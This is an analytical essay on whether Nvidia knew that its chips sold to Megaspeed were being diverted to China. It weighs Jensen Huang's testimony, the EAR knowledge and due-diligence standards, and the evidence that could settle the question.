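Huang's testimony is weak evidence about most of these possibilities. According to the Republican summary in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what due diligence it had done or why it had stopped selling. As chief executive, he might well have left such details to his staff, but if he doesn't know what they checked, he is not well placed to say what they believed.

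Representative Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, accused Huang of "willful blindness" to national security risks. To prove willful blindness in the legal sense, investigators would need evidence that Huang, or someone else whose knowledge counts as Nvidia's, suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it.

Huang's acknowledged relationship with Alice Huang matters here only because he could have learned about Megaspeed's activities from her. If she told him that Megaspeed was sending chips to China, Nvidia's chief executive knew. Nvidia might object that he learned it privately rather than through his job, but that objection would be awkward because he could have stopped the sales. Nothing in his testimony or the joint statement suggests that she told him this. US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. He testified that he did not believe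 she was a spy and never received a government briefing about her. Even if he had suspected her, that would have been a serious red flag about Megaspeed but would not have proved that he knew of diversion.

The statement also covers only sales to a "customer". When a server maker buys Nvidia's chips and sells the finished machines to Megaspeed, Nvidia's customer is arguably the server maker. But General Prohibition Ten applies to the item, so Nvidia could still be liable if it sold chips to an honest server maker while knowing that Megaspeed was about to divert them.

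The statement also refers to diversion "to China", but some of the warning signs point to Chinese use of chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. Dubitsky cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba's Singapore arm lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. If Nvidia's staff had learned of the loan, they might have concluded that Alibaba wanted to rent the chips in Malaysia. Before November 2026, BIS's published advice was that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR. Nvidia could therefore have been aware of a high probability of Chinese rental without being aware of a high probability of smuggling. In his opening statement (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), Scott grouped remote access with smuggling as ways to "evade or outright violate" the rules. For sales made before November 2026, the case could depend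 on whether the rules were evaded or violated.

What Nvidia believed might not matter if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China. The headquarters requirement would then have applied, and since January 2025 BIS has apparently treated that requirement as binding for the most powerful chips regardless of what the seller knew. The public evidence does not establish that the parent was in China. Past state investment doesn't show who owned Megaspeed when the chips shipped, and a loan makes Alibaba a creditor rather than a parent.

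At the hearing, Huang said he believed that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, but maintained that the company had complied with the law. Both can be true, because knowing that some customers are smuggling chips is not the same as being aware of a high probability that a particular one is. But Nvidia will now find it harder to treat the next suspicious order as routine. Its new compliance measures have a similar effect, since Fleet Intelligence, a technology it has deployed to detect smuggling, could reveal facts that the company must then deal with.

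### Was Nvidia required to know who was buying its chips?

In *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, published in National Review the day after the hearing, Geraghty (2026) rejected the argument that Nvidia could not have known what its customers did with their chips. He wrote that the law "says the exact opposite", because companies must perform due diligence on potential customers, ask questions, verify information and refrain from suspicious transactions. He cited the 2018 export statute and BIS's guidance on red flags.

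As a general statement of the law, this is too broad. Under that guidance, a seller need not verify what a customer says unless there is a red flag or another part of the EAR expressly requires it. BIS's statement that exporters must perform "robust due diligence" came in November 2026, after these sales. BIS had earlier adopted a presumption about chips, but it applied to foundries and packagers.

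Geraghty's argument is stronger when applied to Megaspeed in particular. If Nvidia saw red flags, the guidance told it to do much of what he describes, and Megaspeed's age and the scale of its purchases make it reasonable to say that Nvidia did see them. The case for a duty to inquire is very strong after May 2025. He is also right that a seller can't ignore the diversion of its products, since ignoring known facts is evidence of knowledge.

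His opponents' argument also has a weakness, because knowledge under the EAR doesn't depend on whether Nvidia could have found out where the chips were going. Nvidia could have been aware of a high probability that they were going to China even if it had no way to be certain. And if it could easily have found out, that alone doesn't prove that anybody at Nvidia was aware of that probability.

Nvidia knew Megaspeed as a buyer well enough to make it an official cloud partner. The harder questions are who owned Megaspeed, who used its hardware, and whether any of that hardware left the sites Nvidia had on record.

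### The evidence that could settle the argument

To show that Geraghty is right about Nvidia's duty to inquire, an investigator would need to find a red flag that reached Nvidia before a particular sale. It would most likely be in the file Nvidia opened when it accepted Megaspeed as a partner, its sales team's messages or the orders its server makers submitted. An unexplained installation site or a funding source that staff had questioned would be enough. The investigator would then compare the date of the red flag with the date of Nvidia's inquiry, if it made one.

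To bring a knowledge charge against Nvidia under the EAR, BIS would have to identify an actual or planned violation, such as an unlicensed shipment to Shanghai. It would also have to show that someone whose awareness counts as Nvidia's thought the violation highly probable before the company sold or serviced the chips involved. A criminal case would require proof of willfulness as well.

Nvidia's defenders would be right if the files showed that Nvidia had seen no warning signs about Megaspeed before May 2025, or that its staff had investigated any they saw and received convincing answers. Useful records would include site visit reports listing serial numbers, documents showing who owned and financed Megaspeed, and the government's reply when Nvidia asked about ending sales to the company.

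It is also possible that Nvidia failed to ask questions the guidance required and still lacked knowledge of any violation. In that case, Geraghty would be right that the company should have investigated, and Huang could still be right that nobody there believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.
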